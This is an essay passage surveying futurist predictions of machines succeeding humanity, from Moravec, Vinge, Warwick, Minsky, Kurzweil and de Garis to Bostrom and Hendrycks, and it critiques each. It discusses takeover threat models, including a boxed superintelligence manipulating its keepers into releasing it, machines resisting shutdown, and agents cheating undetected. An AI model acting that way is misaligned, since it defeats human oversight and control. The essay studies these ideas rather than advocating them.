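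Patient colonists could also keep their values and copy the hasty strategy, racing as hard as anyone and then spending what was left on lives worth living after the frontier had passed. The instructions would add almost nothing to a seed's weight. If they slowed it by one part in a billion, it would be ten light years behind after travelling ten billion light years. This is a good reply to the claim that only colonists who love speed can win. It is weaker against rivals who burn each star's resources for a tiny gain in speed, because the patient colonists would have to do the same or lose their place. In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) wrote that the character of the frontier depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

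### Whether the urge to compete would last

Moravec's audience at the NASA workshop doubted that immortal minds would still want to compete. According to the notes, the supposed urge to compete would come from human markets, where people would design machines to beat other machines, and it would remain after the people had gone. Participants also asked whether murder would mean the same thing to beings with backup copies.

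Even if only a few minds kept the urge, selection could still favour them. But selection depends on variation, and immortal minds that never change would provide little.

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that this won't protect us from the AIs companies are building now. He relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, which are that individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. He says AIs meet these conditions because companies use many different AIs, build new ones from old ones, and copy whatever works. Nobody has to intend the result, and AI generations could pass in minutes.

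Hendrycks imagines two business agents, one with the rule "never break the law" and the other with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law". The second has more options and will sometimes do better. If the two start out equal in number and firms copy the second 10 percent more often in each generation, it outnumbers the first by more than 100 to one after 50 generations. Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AIs will tend to be selfish, even if some developers make theirs safe.

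The 10 percent could equally favour the honest agent. If courts hold companies liable for what their agents do, a buyer may pay extra for one that never breaks the law, and the cheating agent then disappears by the same arithmetic. Hendrycks accepts that strong coordination could prevent this kind of selection, and the remedies he discusses include regulation and institutions. His argument is most convincing where cheating is profitable and hard to detect.

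He also uses "selfish" very broadly, to cover any behaviour that spreads an AI at the expense of others, whether or not the AI intends it. An AI that does a job well and leaves a person unemployed therefore often counts. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, even includes AIs that help people develop more intelligent but less interpretable systems. AIs can be selfish in this sense without deceiving anyone or seeking power, but the catastrophic conclusion depends on those more specific traits.

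The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied in *The Selfish Machine?* (2024) that AI development is closer to domestication. Breeders choose which animals reproduce and can select docile ones, so competition between breeders doesn't necessarily make dogs more vicious. Boudry and Friederich agree that AIs reproducing without human supervision could become very dangerous. On their view, a robot company under human law is like a farm animal, and Moravec's orphaned research division is like one that has gone feral.

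In a December 2025 talk, *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, Millidge describes the wider worry that AIs which replicate very quickly will compete until no human values are left. He notes that this worry assumes our values are unfit in some sense. That assumption needs a separate argument for each value. Honesty can benefit traders who meet often, and curiosity may well be useful everywhere, but it is harder to see how a sense of humour would help a fast-growing company.

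### Bostrom's two scenarios

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the fullest account of what competition might destroy. He argues against what he calls the Panglossian view, that evolution will keep producing better things because it has done so until now. Past progress may have been luck, since only a planet where evolution went well would have anyone on it to observe the result. Even if it was more than luck, whatever drove it may not last.

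In Bostrom's first scenario, the mindless outsourcers, uploads begin by hiring specialised modules for arithmetic or language, and later hire modules to make their personal decisions. More efficient competitors displace the uploads who prefer to do these things themselves. The economy may end up as a network of modules in which nobody is conscious. It could be richer and more intricate than anything today, but no one would benefit from it. Bostrom does not object to machines as such, and says it makes no fundamental moral difference whether a mind runs on neurons or silicon.

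This resembles Moravec's streamlining, but Moravec expected the process to produce a mind of wonderful clarity, while Bostrom points out that the result may have no experience at all. Bostrom doesn't claim to know whether it would, and he allows that the most efficient groups of modules might be roughly human in scope.

In the second scenario, "all work and no fun", the workers stay conscious but lose whatever made their lives worth living. Love, games, music and friendship helped our ancestors survive or reproduce, but may not help uploads. The fittest future worker might do repetitive work without a break to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output.

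One hope is that art and play would survive as displays of quality, like a peacock's tail. Bostrom answers that many such displays exist to attract mates, which uploads don't need in order to reproduce. Lenders already rely more on bank statements than on Rolex watches, and future minds might prove their quality by hiring an auditor to inspect their workings directly. Some displays would also not be worth preserving.

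Bostrom contrasts "eudaemonic agents", minds that keep consciousness and the enjoyment of life, with minds shaped only to maximise fitness. The fitness-maximisers could drive the eudaemonic agents to extinction, or leave them alone, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while taking nearly all other resources. Bostrom regards this milder outcome as a disaster too, because the lost resources could have supported many worthwhile lives. By that standard, even a secure Earth would be a failure if competition left nothing of value in the rest of the universe.

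### The singleton and its dangers

Bostrom doubts that society could prevent the wrong kind of mind from arising. Error-correcting codes can stop random mutations, but new traits also come from learning and combining old modules in new ways. Some people alive today would gladly copy themselves and give up leisure to get ahead. He prefers to change which minds succeed, for instance by taxing outsourcing and subsidising minds that enjoy life.

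The tax has to apply everywhere, because a country that subsidises enjoyment grows more slowly than one that doesn't, and selection then starts again between countries. Bostrom therefore concludes that only a *singleton* could control evolution. A singleton is a single decision-making body at the top level with no outside competitors. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance, a superintelligent machine, or even a widely shared moral code that enforces itself. It would not have to run people's lives, and could permit many kinds of mind as long as they didn't crowd out the eudaemonic ones.

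Bostrom himself raises the most serious objection, which is that a singleton would reduce some risks but increase others, including the risk that an oppressive regime becomes global and permanent. Bad governments today face rivals, and their subjects can sometimes leave. A singleton designed to prevent challenges to its constitution would remove both checks, whether the constitution was good or bad. For this reason Bostrom treats the question of what to do now separately, and he never claims that his bleak scenarios are the default.

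The tax code would also need a test for enjoyment. Any module that passed would receive the subsidy, so competition would favour modules that imitate a happy mind with the fewest resources. A singleton that couldn't tell real experience from imitation might subsidise modules that enjoy nothing, which is the outcome Bostrom fears.

Bostrom considers one way eudaemonic agents might survive without deliberate design. In a war over resources, advanced minds might be able to commit themselves permanently and verifiably to an alliance. Some eudaemonic agents could bargain for a place on the winning side and be permanently safe. This weakens the claim that they must lose to more efficient rivals. But the winning alliance would be a kind of singleton, and Bostrom thinks it would be better to build one without the war.

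Bostrom would give every space colonist and its offspring a fundamental desire to obey the singleton's basic laws. Moravec's built-in law works the same way, but he let people leave Earth with no mandatory law and expected former companies to rewrite their built-in laws. Bostrom's singleton could allow neither, and it would have to delay wide settlement until its methods of control were reliable, since according to Hanson anyone who left early might be impossible to catch.

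## Takeover, merger and war in other futurists' scenarios

Hugo de Garis, an Australian researcher who built artificial brains, expected that an attempt to impose controls like those of Bostrom's singleton would start a war that would kill billions. Other futurists of the 1990s thought that machines would take over without much of a fight, or that people would merge with them and leave no opposing sides. Nearly all shared Moravec's confidence in the technology, but they disagreed about what would drive the change, whether humans would choose it, what would happen to people who declined, and whether it would be good.

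### Vinge's runaway

In Moravec's scenario, robots take four decades to advance from reptile-level to human-level intelligence. Vinge, who spoke at the same NASA symposium, thought the "Post-Human era" might begin within a month or two of the first breakthrough, or even within a day or two. The full text of his talk, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), takes the mechanism from the statistician I. J. Good. Good argued in the 1960s that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that outdoes people at all such activities will design better machines, which will design better ones still. He called it the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Vinge thought such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits.

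He said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030, so his window has four years left. He said one sign that he was wrong would be computer hardware performance starting to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers couldn't automate the increasingly complex design work. Hardware kept improving, but that doesn't show that a runaway is coming.

Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised nanotechnology, had proposed keeping superhuman machines behind physical barriers or under built-in rules, so that people could examine their results before using them. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. While the masters spend one minute on a message, the prisoner has almost two years to plan the next. Vinge argued that the prisoner would eventually give "helpful advice" that incidentally opened the door. The argument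 works only if the masters act on advice they don't fully understand. They could ask only for things they can check, such as mathematical proofs, but the prisoner would then be much less useful to them.

Vinge saw a similar drawback in rules. He thought that any strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than one without them, and that competition would favour the dangerous version. This is a direct objection to Moravec's built-in law. Moravec could answer with his police clauses, but those work only once most of the powerful machines are lawful, and Vinge was worried about the people and governments who decide what to build.

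He had hoped that what he called intelligence amplification, using computers to make people cleverer, would be a safer route. He expected it to be much easier than pure AI, since evolution has already solved the hardest problems in humans. He wrote that a PhD with a good workstation could probably get top marks on any existing written intelligence test. His suggested projects ranged from better networks for teams to electrodes in the nervous system, which even at 100 bits a second would help stroke victims who had to communicate through menus.

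He also wanted chess tournaments to admit teams of humans and computers. Garry Kasparov played such a match in 1998, and for some years good teams could beat the best programs. The programs then improved so much that a human partner now adds little. If other work goes the same way, amplification will keep people in charge only while they still contribute.

Vinge ended up unsure that amplifying human intelligence was any safer than building a machine mind from scratch. One of his informal reviewers pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Humans are also shaped by millions of years of deadly competition, and a mind built from scratch might be gentler. Vinge claimed only that amplification might give people more options.

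Vinge's best hope for humans who stayed unaltered was benign treatment, perhaps with "the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves". Moravec's retired humans live in much the same way, except that he wanted their mastery to be legally real. Vinge thought it might be scarier than extinction if minds of roughly human ability survived as components of larger ones, some of them doing nothing but signal processing.

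### Warwick and the off switch

Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at Reading University, argued that humans dominate the Earth because they are its most intelligent species, so they will stop dominating it when machines are more intelligent. In *Come in humans, your time is up* (Warwick, 1997), a newspaper article that appeared the day after his book *March of the Machines*, he added that the machines needn't be conscious or think as people do.

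Warwick's example was an arms race. A country builds a defence system that answers an attack without waiting for human approval, and then makes it more intelligent. The system might decide to fire first, particularly if the enemy has a similar one. The side with the more intelligent system wins, so both sides have to keep improving theirs. Neither can switch its system off without becoming very vulnerable. This is the strongest part of his case, since it requires only ordinary military caution and no ill will from the machines. It explains how people could lose control of a war, but not why machines would rule them afterwards.

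Warwick's argument relied on self-preservation. According to *In the Mind of the Machine* (Andrew, 1999), a review of the book's revised edition, the threat comes from machines that people give this goal or that evolve it. The likeliest candidates are autonomous weapons and networks that trade on the stock market. Selection could make self-preservation common without anyone designing it. Suppose one machine in a hundred resists being switched off, and owners try to retire half of their machines every year. After seven years, the resisters would outnumber the other remaining machines. But owners also buy new machines, and few would reorder a model that wouldn't turn off. The argument therefore applies better to systems that people can't do without, or that copy themselves, than to household robots.

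Warwick told his readers to prepare for "a life of slavery", with human farms and perhaps human pets. Andrew reports that the book also suggests machines might hunt people for sport and stage gladiatorial combats. None of this follows from self-preservation, which gives a machine a reason to disarm anyone who can stop it but no reason to keep human labourers when robots do the work better. On Moravec's economics, these labourers would be redundant and not worth enslaving.

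Whitby (2000), in *The supposed inevitability of robot domination*, objects that intelligence doesn't bring power, since the cleverest people don't run human societies. He also complains that writers such as Warwick give machines no motive for domination. That is a little unfair if Warwick's book says what Andrew reports about self-preservation, though it is a good reply to the gladiators. Andrew has a better objection, which is that Warwick compares a growing network of machines with a single brain that can't grow, when the real contest would be between a breakaway group of machines and people helped by loyal ones. Takeover looks less likely in that contest, as long as the loyal machines stay loyal.

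Warwick's dates vary by source. He told The Independent that machines could match some human thinking within 50 years and begin to take over by the end of the next century. The publisher's blurb for his *March of the Machines* said robots might be as intelligent as humans in ten years, and credited him with calling for an anti-proliferation treaty. He plainly didn't welcome the takeover, and he later tried another way to avoid it. In 1998 and 2002 surgeons put electronic implants in his arm, the second connected to a nerve.

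### Merging one part at a time

In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, Marvin Minsky (1994), one of the founders of AI research, began his account of machine succession with medicine. The average life span had risen from about 22 years in ancient Rome to about 75, he observed, while the maximum had stayed near 115. Surgeons were already replacing some worn-out organs, and he expected them to learn to replace the rest. A brain transplant would not help, because the patient would lose the knowledge and processes that make up a person's identity. He expected researchers to connect devices to the brain, perhaps through millions of tiny electrodes, and eventually to replace every part of it.

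He wrote that "we'll be making ourselves into machines", so he saw little sense in asking whether machines would replace "us". He expected robots to inherit the Earth, but he preferred to think of them, as Moravec did, as our "mind-children".

Minsky made the job of replacing a brain look smaller than it is. He cited Thomas Landauer of Bell Communications Research, who had reviewed experiments on memory and found that people can't take in and retain more than about 2 bits a second for long. Learning at that rate for twelve hours a day over 100 years comes to about three billion bits, less than a compact disc holds. Moravec allowed about 300,000 times as much for encoding a brain. The two figures don't conflict, because Landauer measured what people can remember on a test and Moravec was estimating the machinery that does the remembering, which anyone replacing a brain would also need to copy.

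In Minsky's scenario, people who want longer lives and greater wisdom choose the change one operation at a time. But when he tried the idea on several audiences, at least three quarters seemed to feel that human lives were already too long. They asked whether five hundred years wouldn't be boring, and what they would do if they outlived their friends. His scientist friends had few such concerns. Minsky found the majority's attitude worrying and wondered whether people with so little to lose might be dangerous, but he didn't say how those people would live among neighbours who thought a million times faster.

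Kurzweil's *Merging Human and Machine* (2000) gives a timeline much like the one in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. In 2029 tiny robots in the bloodstream provide implants that improve memory and reasoning. By 2099 there is no clear distinction between humans and computers, and people who exist as software vastly outnumber those who still think with neurons. Many of the software people are machine intelligences that grew out of models of human thought and claim to be human. Unlike Hanson's uploads, they never had a biological life.

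Nobody is forced to have an implant in this timeline, but people without one can't "meaningfully participate in dialogs" with people who have one. Refusing therefore means dropping out of most of what goes on. Someone who prefers to stay as they are might still accept an implant to keep a job or talk to their grandchildren.

The merger would be lopsided by Kurzweil's own estimates. He expected $1,000 to buy the computing capacity of about 1,000 human brains by 2029. Anyone who connected that much computing to their brain would immediately be about 99.9 percent machine, measured by capacity. The biological part could still set the goals, but Kurzweil doesn't explain in his timeline how it would keep doing so.

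Kurzweil has hardly changed the plan since. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), subtitled *When We Merge with AI*, he still predicts human-level AI in 2029 and the Singularity in 2045, and expects people to extend their brains with virtual neurons in the cloud. Merging can prevent a takeover only if people can connect themselves to the machines before the machines surpass them, but AI has so far advanced much faster than implants, which still mainly help people with disabilities. Kurzweil's forecasts alarmed the computer scientist Bill Joy, who called for limits on research, but Kurzweil has always looked forward to the merger.

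De Garis thought it naïve to expect merging to keep the peace. In a draft of his book *The Artilect War* (de Garis, 2001), he argued that merging would work only if all of humanity changed at the same rate. He calculated that a grain of matter the size of a sugar crystal could out-compute a human brain by a factor of trillions. In his example, a mother who added such a grain to her baby's brain would have a child that used about a trillionth of its capacity for human thoughts. People who opposed superintelligent machines would fear such a child as much as the machines, and would be more suspicious of everyone else because they couldn't tell by looking who had been modified.

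### De Garis and the road to war

An "artilect", short for artificial intellect, is de Garis's word for a machine far more intelligent than any human. In *The 21st. Century Artilect*, de Garis (1990) argued that nobody could be sure how such a machine would treat people if it experimented on its own structure. It could use its highest-level rules to judge all its other changes, but it would have nothing higher by which to judge a change to those rules, and the only test might be which version survived. Designers could give it something like Asimov's laws at the start and still have no idea what it would believe later. Moravec's Exes avoid this problem by not changing their constitutions, though that mainly protects the Exes themselves.

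De Garis expected this uncertainty to divide humanity. "Cosmists" would want to build artilects anyway, as the next step in evolution and almost as a religion. "Terrans" (at first he called them "Terras") would hold that the only way to be certain of surviving is never to build them. De Garis's draft describes how the quarrel might turn into a war:

1. Companies sell household robots that become noticeably cleverer every year, and their owners begin to ask where this will stop.
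2. The public takes sides. Terran extremists sabotage the companies and assassinate their leaders.
3. A machine does something terrible. It might poison its owners, or a military system might get out of control.
4. Governments ban machines above a certain intelligence. Cosmists move to countries without a ban, until further accidents and perhaps embargoes bring those countries into line.
5. A few hundred Cosmists set up a secret colony on an asteroid, posing as miners or a religious order, and develop both artilects and weapons.
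6. The Terrans find out and threaten to destroy the colony, and the Cosmists threaten the Earth in return.

In this version, if the Terrans win, new Cosmists try again a few decades later, and the cycle repeats until they succeed. In a 2008 conference paper summarising his 2005 book, also called *The Artilect War*, de Garis gave the war a simpler trigger. The Terrans strike first, because every year of waiting makes the artilects stronger. They seize a world government and start killing Cosmists, who expected this and have their own weapons. The later version is more convincing about motive, since each side has reason to fear delay, but it requires a world government that a single faction can capture.

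Both versions of de Garis's scenario require machine intelligence to develop slowly enough. He defined "climbing time" as the years between the first signs of real intelligence in machines and the start of the runaway. If it lasted less than about five years, he thought, the dispute wouldn't have time to become a war. He expected it to last at least ten years and begin no earlier than 2030, by which time space travel would be cheap enough for the Cosmists to leave. Machines that can hold a conversation arrived years before 2030, and asteroid colonies are still a distant prospect. A fast runaway of the kind Vinge described would prevent this war, but by de Garis's reasoning people might then have to fight the machines, with no chance of winning.

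His estimate of the death toll is much weaker. De Garis plotted one million deaths for the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million for the First World War and 50 to 100 million for the Second, and extended the line to billions by the late 21st century. He omitted the Taiping Rebellion in China, which killed perhaps 20 million people in the 1850s and 1860s. With that war on the graph, the toll hardly rises between the 1860s and 1918. No war since 1945 has come close to his line. A war with future weapons could kill billions, but the graph is not evidence that one will.

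De Garis also asked his lecture audiences to vote on whether humanity should build artilects. He had expected about 10 percent to say yes, but usually 40 to 60 percent did. He took the even split as a sign that the conflict would be bitter. But people who attend a talk on godlike machines are not a representative sample, and voting yes in a lecture hall has no consequences. De Garis himself believed that most people would side with the Terrans when they actually had to choose.

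He couldn't settle on a side. Publicly he was a Terran who wanted to raise the alarm, but privately he was a Cosmist who thought it would be a "cosmic tragedy" never to build artilects. He kept building artificial brains, arguing that dangerous ones were decades away and that useful ones would free people from boring work.

Finney (1997), in the mailing-list post *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, noted that de Garis's scenario resembles Moravec's. In both, the builders of superintelligence end up in space and the cautious stay on Earth. Moravec expected the separation to bring temporary stability, while de Garis expected the Terrans to pursue the Cosmists and try to destroy them. In 1990 de Garis had considered shipping the Cosmists to a distant planet, an idea similar to Moravec's later offer of severance pay and a homestead in space. But he doubted that Terran politicians would accept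 the risk of the artilects coming back. Moravec later forecast the kind of future for Earth that the Terrans would fear.

### Why only Moravec has a pension

| Author | What drives the change | Do humans choose it? | Those who decline | Does the author welcome it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | Commercial competition | Partly, by voting and by leaving Earth | Retire in comfort, at least for a while | Yes |
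| Vinge | Machines that design better machines | Only the starting conditions | Kind treatment at best | Awed but uneasy |
| Warwick | Military rivalry and dependence on machines | No | Slavery, like everyone else | No |
| Minsky | The wish for longer life and greater wisdom | Yes, one part at a time | Not discussed | Yes |
| Kurzweil | Accelerating progress in computing | Yes, under growing pressure | Live on, but can't keep up | Yes |
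| De Garis | Industry, armies and a new religion | Yes, and they fight over it | War, then perhaps extermination | Torn |

All six expected computing power to keep growing until machines surpassed the human brain, and none thought unaltered humans would remain the most capable minds on Earth. They also expected machines to take over much human work, or at least assumed that machines could. Vinge wrote that predictions of "true technological unemployment" would finally come true. De Garis imagined robots doing the dirty and dangerous jobs while people had more fun. In Kurzweil's scenario for 2029, production, agriculture and transportation employ almost nobody, yet the vast majority of people have their basic needs met.

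Of the other scenarios, Kurzweil's 2029 comes closest to Moravec's welfare path, but Kurzweil doesn't say who owns the machines or why the owners would share what they produce. Moravec's version has taxpayers, voters and a falling pension age. The other futurists had little use for such arrangements. Vinge's runaway would happen too fast for a legislature to pass a tax bill, and Warwick's machines would no longer obey people. Minsky and Kurzweil were mainly interested in people who change, and those people wouldn't need a pension. De Garis expected the two camps to be at war. Moravec's pension can therefore last only if the machines improve slowly and stay obedient, many people choose to remain human, and those people let the others leave in peace.

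## Are the successors our descendants or our replacements?

Minsky and Moravec could write calmly about robots inheriting the Earth because they thought of the robots as family. In *Robot*, Moravec expected intelligent machines to grow from us, learn our skills and share our goals and values, and he concluded that we can view them as "children of our minds". He told Platt that they would no more make us extinct than a new generation of children makes its parents extinct. The AI researcher Richard Sutton has since made a similar comparison.

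### The mind-children argument

Moravec's claim rests on three premises:

1. What counts in descent is what parents pass on, which need not be genes.
2. Machines will inherit our skills and values.
3. If heirs who carry on what counts take their parents' place, nothing important has died out.

Adoption supports the first premise. Adoptive parents pass on their language, religion and customs but no DNA, and nobody thinks they have failed to have a child. Moravec gave a further reason in *Mind Children*, which is that our genes usually survive in our relatives, while too many "hard-earned aspects of our mental existence" die with us. A machine that preserved those aspects might even be a better heir than a biological child.

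An adopted child feels pain, gets lonely and will grow old, just like its parents, whatever they teach it. A machine that we raised with our values would lack this common nature. And if an adopted son rejects everything his parents taught him, he is still their son because they raised him. So passing on our values may be neither necessary nor sufficient for making something our child.

The Etruscans are a harder case for the second premise. Rome absorbed their cities, Roman officials went on consulting Etruscan diviners for centuries, and Etruscan families became Roman ones. But the Etruscan language died out, and scholars can now read its letters but only partly understand it. The Romans kept what they found useful. Machines that took over human culture would do much the same, and they might drop parts of it that we value.

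The successors could also learn our skills without our values, which were the part of the inheritance that was supposed to reassure us. If a company trains a machine on everything people have ever written, then rewards it only for keeping customers online, the machine may write a moving letter about a mother's love whenever that keeps someone reading. It would understand human values about as well as a good con artist does, without sharing them.

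Minsky (1984), in an afterword to Vinge's novella *True Names*, warned that when we let servants choose the means, we may discover too late that they have misunderstood our goals. He also thought people deceive themselves when they say they know what they want but can't express it. Designers can't write down values they have never worked out. But children pick up unstated values by example, and a machine trained on human behaviour might too.

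Even a successful inheritance might not last. Moravec (1986) argued in *Dualism Through Reductionism* that long-term survival requires changes "in directions not of your own choosing". He therefore thought it made no ultimate difference whether machines carried on our heritage alone or together with uploaded people, because competition would shape both into the same thing. On that view, the machines would start with our values but eventually abandon them.

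Human values drift as well, but more slowly. If each generation keeps 95 percent of its parents' values, only about 8 percent are left after 50 generations, which for humans takes more than 1,200 years. In *After Life*, Moravec expected machine minds to design their own smarter progeny at a greatly accelerated pace. If they did so once a month, 50 generations would take about four years, within the lifetimes of the people who built the first one.

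The third premise is the weakest. Parents die of old age whether or not they have children, but in the future Moravec described to Platt, humanity ends because the machines want its planet. Those humans could otherwise have gone on having children. *Mind Children* itself describes the human race as "usurped by its own artificial progeny", whereas children normally inherit without usurping their parents.

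The comparison works better if people give up biological children by choice. Spinney (2026), in *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?*, reports a Silicon Valley dinner at which the host told his guests, all AI workers, that they were the last generation who would need to think about procreating biologically, and that they could upload their consciousnesses instead. But an upload is supposed to be the same person, not someone new as a child would be.

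### Neuron replacement and pattern identity

Moravec's case for uploading goes back to high school. According to Platt, when another student said that no machine could be truly human, Moravec proposed replacing a person's neurons one at a time with artificial parts that did the same job. He asked at what point the humanness would disappear.

Moravec makes the same argument with his robot surgeon. In the 1986 version, the surgeon simulates the brain in clumps of about 100 neurons, and the patient checks each simulation with a button that switches it in and out. A brain of 100 billion neurons has a billion such clumps, so testing each one for a second would take about 32 years.

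Small changes can add up, so a person may not survive the whole series of replacements even if no single one seems big enough to end their life. Someone who loses hair one strand at a time can still go bald. The button is also a poor test, because an accurate simulation sends the rest of the brain the same signals as the clump did. The patient will therefore report no difference even if some experience has gone.

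In *Matter Over Mind*, a review of *Mind Children* for The New York Review of Books, the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose (1990) worried that the patient's consciousness might fade without the patient noticing. Losing a small part of the brain can be hard to detect, and as the surgeon removed more, less of the conscious self would remain to detect anything. The philosopher David Chalmers later argued that such fading is implausible, because halfway through, a patient who could still think clearly would insist that colours looked as vivid as ever and be wrong about nearly all of his own experience. That is a good reason to doubt that awareness would fade, but nobody knows what having half a simulated brain would be like.

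The operation is based on a theory that Moravec called *pattern identity*, which holds that a person is the pattern and process going on in a head and body, and "the rest is mere jelly". He contrasted it with *body identity*, the view that a person survives only if the material of the body does. To illustrate the difference, he imagined a transmitter that takes a traveller apart, atom by atom, and sends instructions for building an identical body elsewhere. The traveller survives this according to pattern identity but not according to body identity.

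The usual objection is that the transmitter could send the instructions to two places. Suppose Dora arrives in both Boston and Rome. If each arrival is Dora, they should be the same person, yet an hour later one is eating lunch and the other is asleep. Moravec replied that a message printed in a thousand books is still one message. At the moment of arrival there is one person in two bodies, and she becomes two people as their experiences diverge. Killing one body immediately would not destroy a person, since the other could still do everything Dora might have done, but killing one after a year would be murder. He admitted that it is about as hard to say when one person becomes two as it is to say when a fetus becomes a person.

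Dora still can't tell which of the two she will be. Both have an equal claim to be her, but after a year they can't both be her. The philosopher Derek Parfit concluded that identity isn't what matters in survival, and that it is enough if someone carries on her memories and character. His view preserves most of what Moravec wanted, but it makes each copy something like a very close descendant.

Moravec compared the fear of dying when a recent backup exists to a fear of flying, an instinct left over from our "one-copy past". But a nervous passenger can check airline accident statistics, and no such figures exist for duplicates, so the fear of dying may or may not be mistaken.

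The New Atlantis quotes a critic who says that arguments for identity transfer can't be stated without invoking something nonphysical, because phrases like "my brain" and "my body" assume an owner separate from both. This criticism would hardly have embarrassed Moravec, who used the word "dualism" in his title. He thought that minds consisted entirely of interacting matter, but that they had an identity apart from their machinery because they could be copied.

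Pattern identity also implies less immortality than it seems to. Moravec expected uploaded people to trade memories and skills until they remembered mostly other people's experiences and "the very concept of you" became fuzzy. If the pattern is the person, that person is gone by then, though parts of the pattern would be spread everywhere, much as a great-grandmother's genes are spread among her descendants.

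### Resurrection by simulation

Moravec suggested that future minds could resurrect people who die too early to upload. In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, he supposed that a powerful enough mind could remember a past person in such detail that the person would be alive inside the memory. If future minds spent even a tiny fraction of their energy on human history, they would replay all of it many times, sometimes accurately and sometimes with artistic improvements. He told Platt that robots were much more likely to resurrect us than our biological children were.

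He also thought we are probably in a replay now. The original happens at most once, so with 999 replays, someone who couldn't tell which one they were in would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being in the original. The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends on the replays happening and on the people in them having experiences.

The successors would first need to find out what the dead were like. Moravec expected them to do this by tracing atomic events backwards in time. Penrose called this "a total misconception", because nobody could know the present state of the world accurately enough and no amount of computing power would help. If errors grew tenfold for every day traced back, reconstructing a day a century ago would require measurements accurate to about 36,500 extra decimal places. Some of the evidence has also left Earth: light that bounced off someone's face in 1900 is now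 more than 120 light years away, and no machine can catch up with it.

Successors could still build a plausible person from letters, photographs and DNA, and guess the rest. Under the pattern theory, a faithful copy is as good as the original, but a person built partly from guesses isn't a faithful copy. Moravec even remarked in the 1986 essay that a superintelligence contemplating someone would have no obligation to model every detail and might skip the boring parts.

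A perfect replay only repeats days that the person has already lived, but most people who hope to survive death want new ones. The simulation could continue past the original death, but the person's life would then depend on a host who can edit the program or lose interest in it.

In *Simulation, Consciousness, Existence* (1998), Moravec argued that every possible world exists as an abstract mathematical object and that running a simulation only lets us view one. On this view, the suffering in a simulated world exists whether or not anyone runs the simulation, so people who simulate others in agony are "not necessarily more wicked" than novelists with unhappy characters. By the same reasoning, a happy afterlife for everyone who ever died exists even if no machine computes it, so the dead would not need successors to bring them back.

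### Penrose, Searle and McGinn against Moravec

Penrose's main philosophical complaint about *Mind Children* was that it treated a disputed theory of mind as settled. He set out three views of the mind that lead to very different kinds of succession.

| View | Can computers match human abilities? | Would they be conscious? | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong AI, which Moravec accepted | Yes | Yes | Conscious machines take over |
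| John Searle's view | Yes | No, computing isn't enough | Unconscious machines take over |
| Penrose's own view | No | No | Humans stay in charge |

Penrose held that conscious thought depends on physical processes that no computation can reproduce. In a summary of the theory for *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, Penrose (1990) placed these processes in an important gap in present physics, so his view depends on physics that nobody has yet found. His view has also held up the worst. He expected that computers would never achieve genuine understanding or insight, and that people would therefore continue to guide society. AI systems now prove long-open mathematical conjectures. Penrose could say that they do it without understanding, but machines capable of such work could presumably also take over without understanding.

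Moravec estimated that the sensory and motor parts of the brain may have a million times the effective computing power of the conscious part. Penrose asked why, if computation produces awareness, it does so in that tiny fraction and not in the rest.

The philosopher John Searle reviewed Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* for The New York Review of Books in April 1999. He accepted all of Kurzweil's forecasts about computing power for the sake of argument, but thought them irrelevant because of the *Chinese Room*, a thought experiment he had published in 1980. In it, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book. People pass in questions written in Chinese, and he follows the rules for matching symbols with other symbols to produce answers as good as a native speaker's, without understanding a word. Since a computer also only follows rules for symbols, Searle concluded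 that running a program can't by itself produce understanding.

Searle said that simulating a process is different from carrying it out. A perfect simulation of a stomach won't digest a pizza, and he saw no more reason to expect a simulated brain to be conscious. He thought that the brain is a machine and that different hardware could be conscious if it had the brain's causal powers. But he also said we have very little idea how the brain produces consciousness, which makes it hard to tell which machines would qualify.

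In the debate over neuron replacement, Kurzweil pointed to implants such as artificial cochleas, which really do part of the nervous system's job, and asked what would stop doctors from replacing the rest. Searle answered that anyone who relies on parts with the right physical effects has given up the claim that we are software. In Moravec's scenario, by contrast, the surgeon installs software. Kurzweil accused Searle of attacking a caricature of his book in a letter to The New York Review of Books.

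In *Hello, HAL* (1999), the philosopher Colin McGinn reviewed *Robot* alongside Kurzweil's book and called Moravec's forecasts "good knockabout stuff". He was much harder on the philosophy, complaining of "bizarre, confused, incomprehensible things" about consciousness as an abstraction, like number. According to Tech Monitor, he also thought the books relied too much on the Turing test, which judges a machine by whether it can pass for a person in conversation.

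Moravec answered both reviews with letters. In *Letter re. "Hello, HAL"*, Moravec (1999) objected to the Chinese Room argument, saying that the understanding would be in the changing pattern of symbols on paper and that the man would be only a cog. He estimated that the man would need perhaps 50,000 years and billions of notes to produce one second of intelligent conversation. His own 1998 figure for the brain, 100 trillion operations a second, implies a much longer time, about three million years if the man did one operation a second.

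Philosophers call this the systems reply, and an earlier letter to The New York Review of Books had accused Searle of misunderstanding it. Searle answered by having the man memorise the rule book and do all the work in his head. The man is then the whole system, and he still doesn't know any Chinese. Although Moravec's numbers weaken the thought experiment, since our intuitions about a man with a book may be worthless for a process lasting millions of years, they don't show that the paper understands anything.

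Moravec's (1999) *Letter re. John Searle's review of Ray Kurzweil* added a theory of inner experience. We attribute beliefs and feelings to other people, along with the ability to make such attributions themselves. A machine with that ability can attribute feelings to itself, whatever outsiders think, and Moravec believed that this gives it an inner life. But Searle had already observed that he could program his computer to print "I am conscious", so Moravec needed some way to tell a true report from a false one like this.

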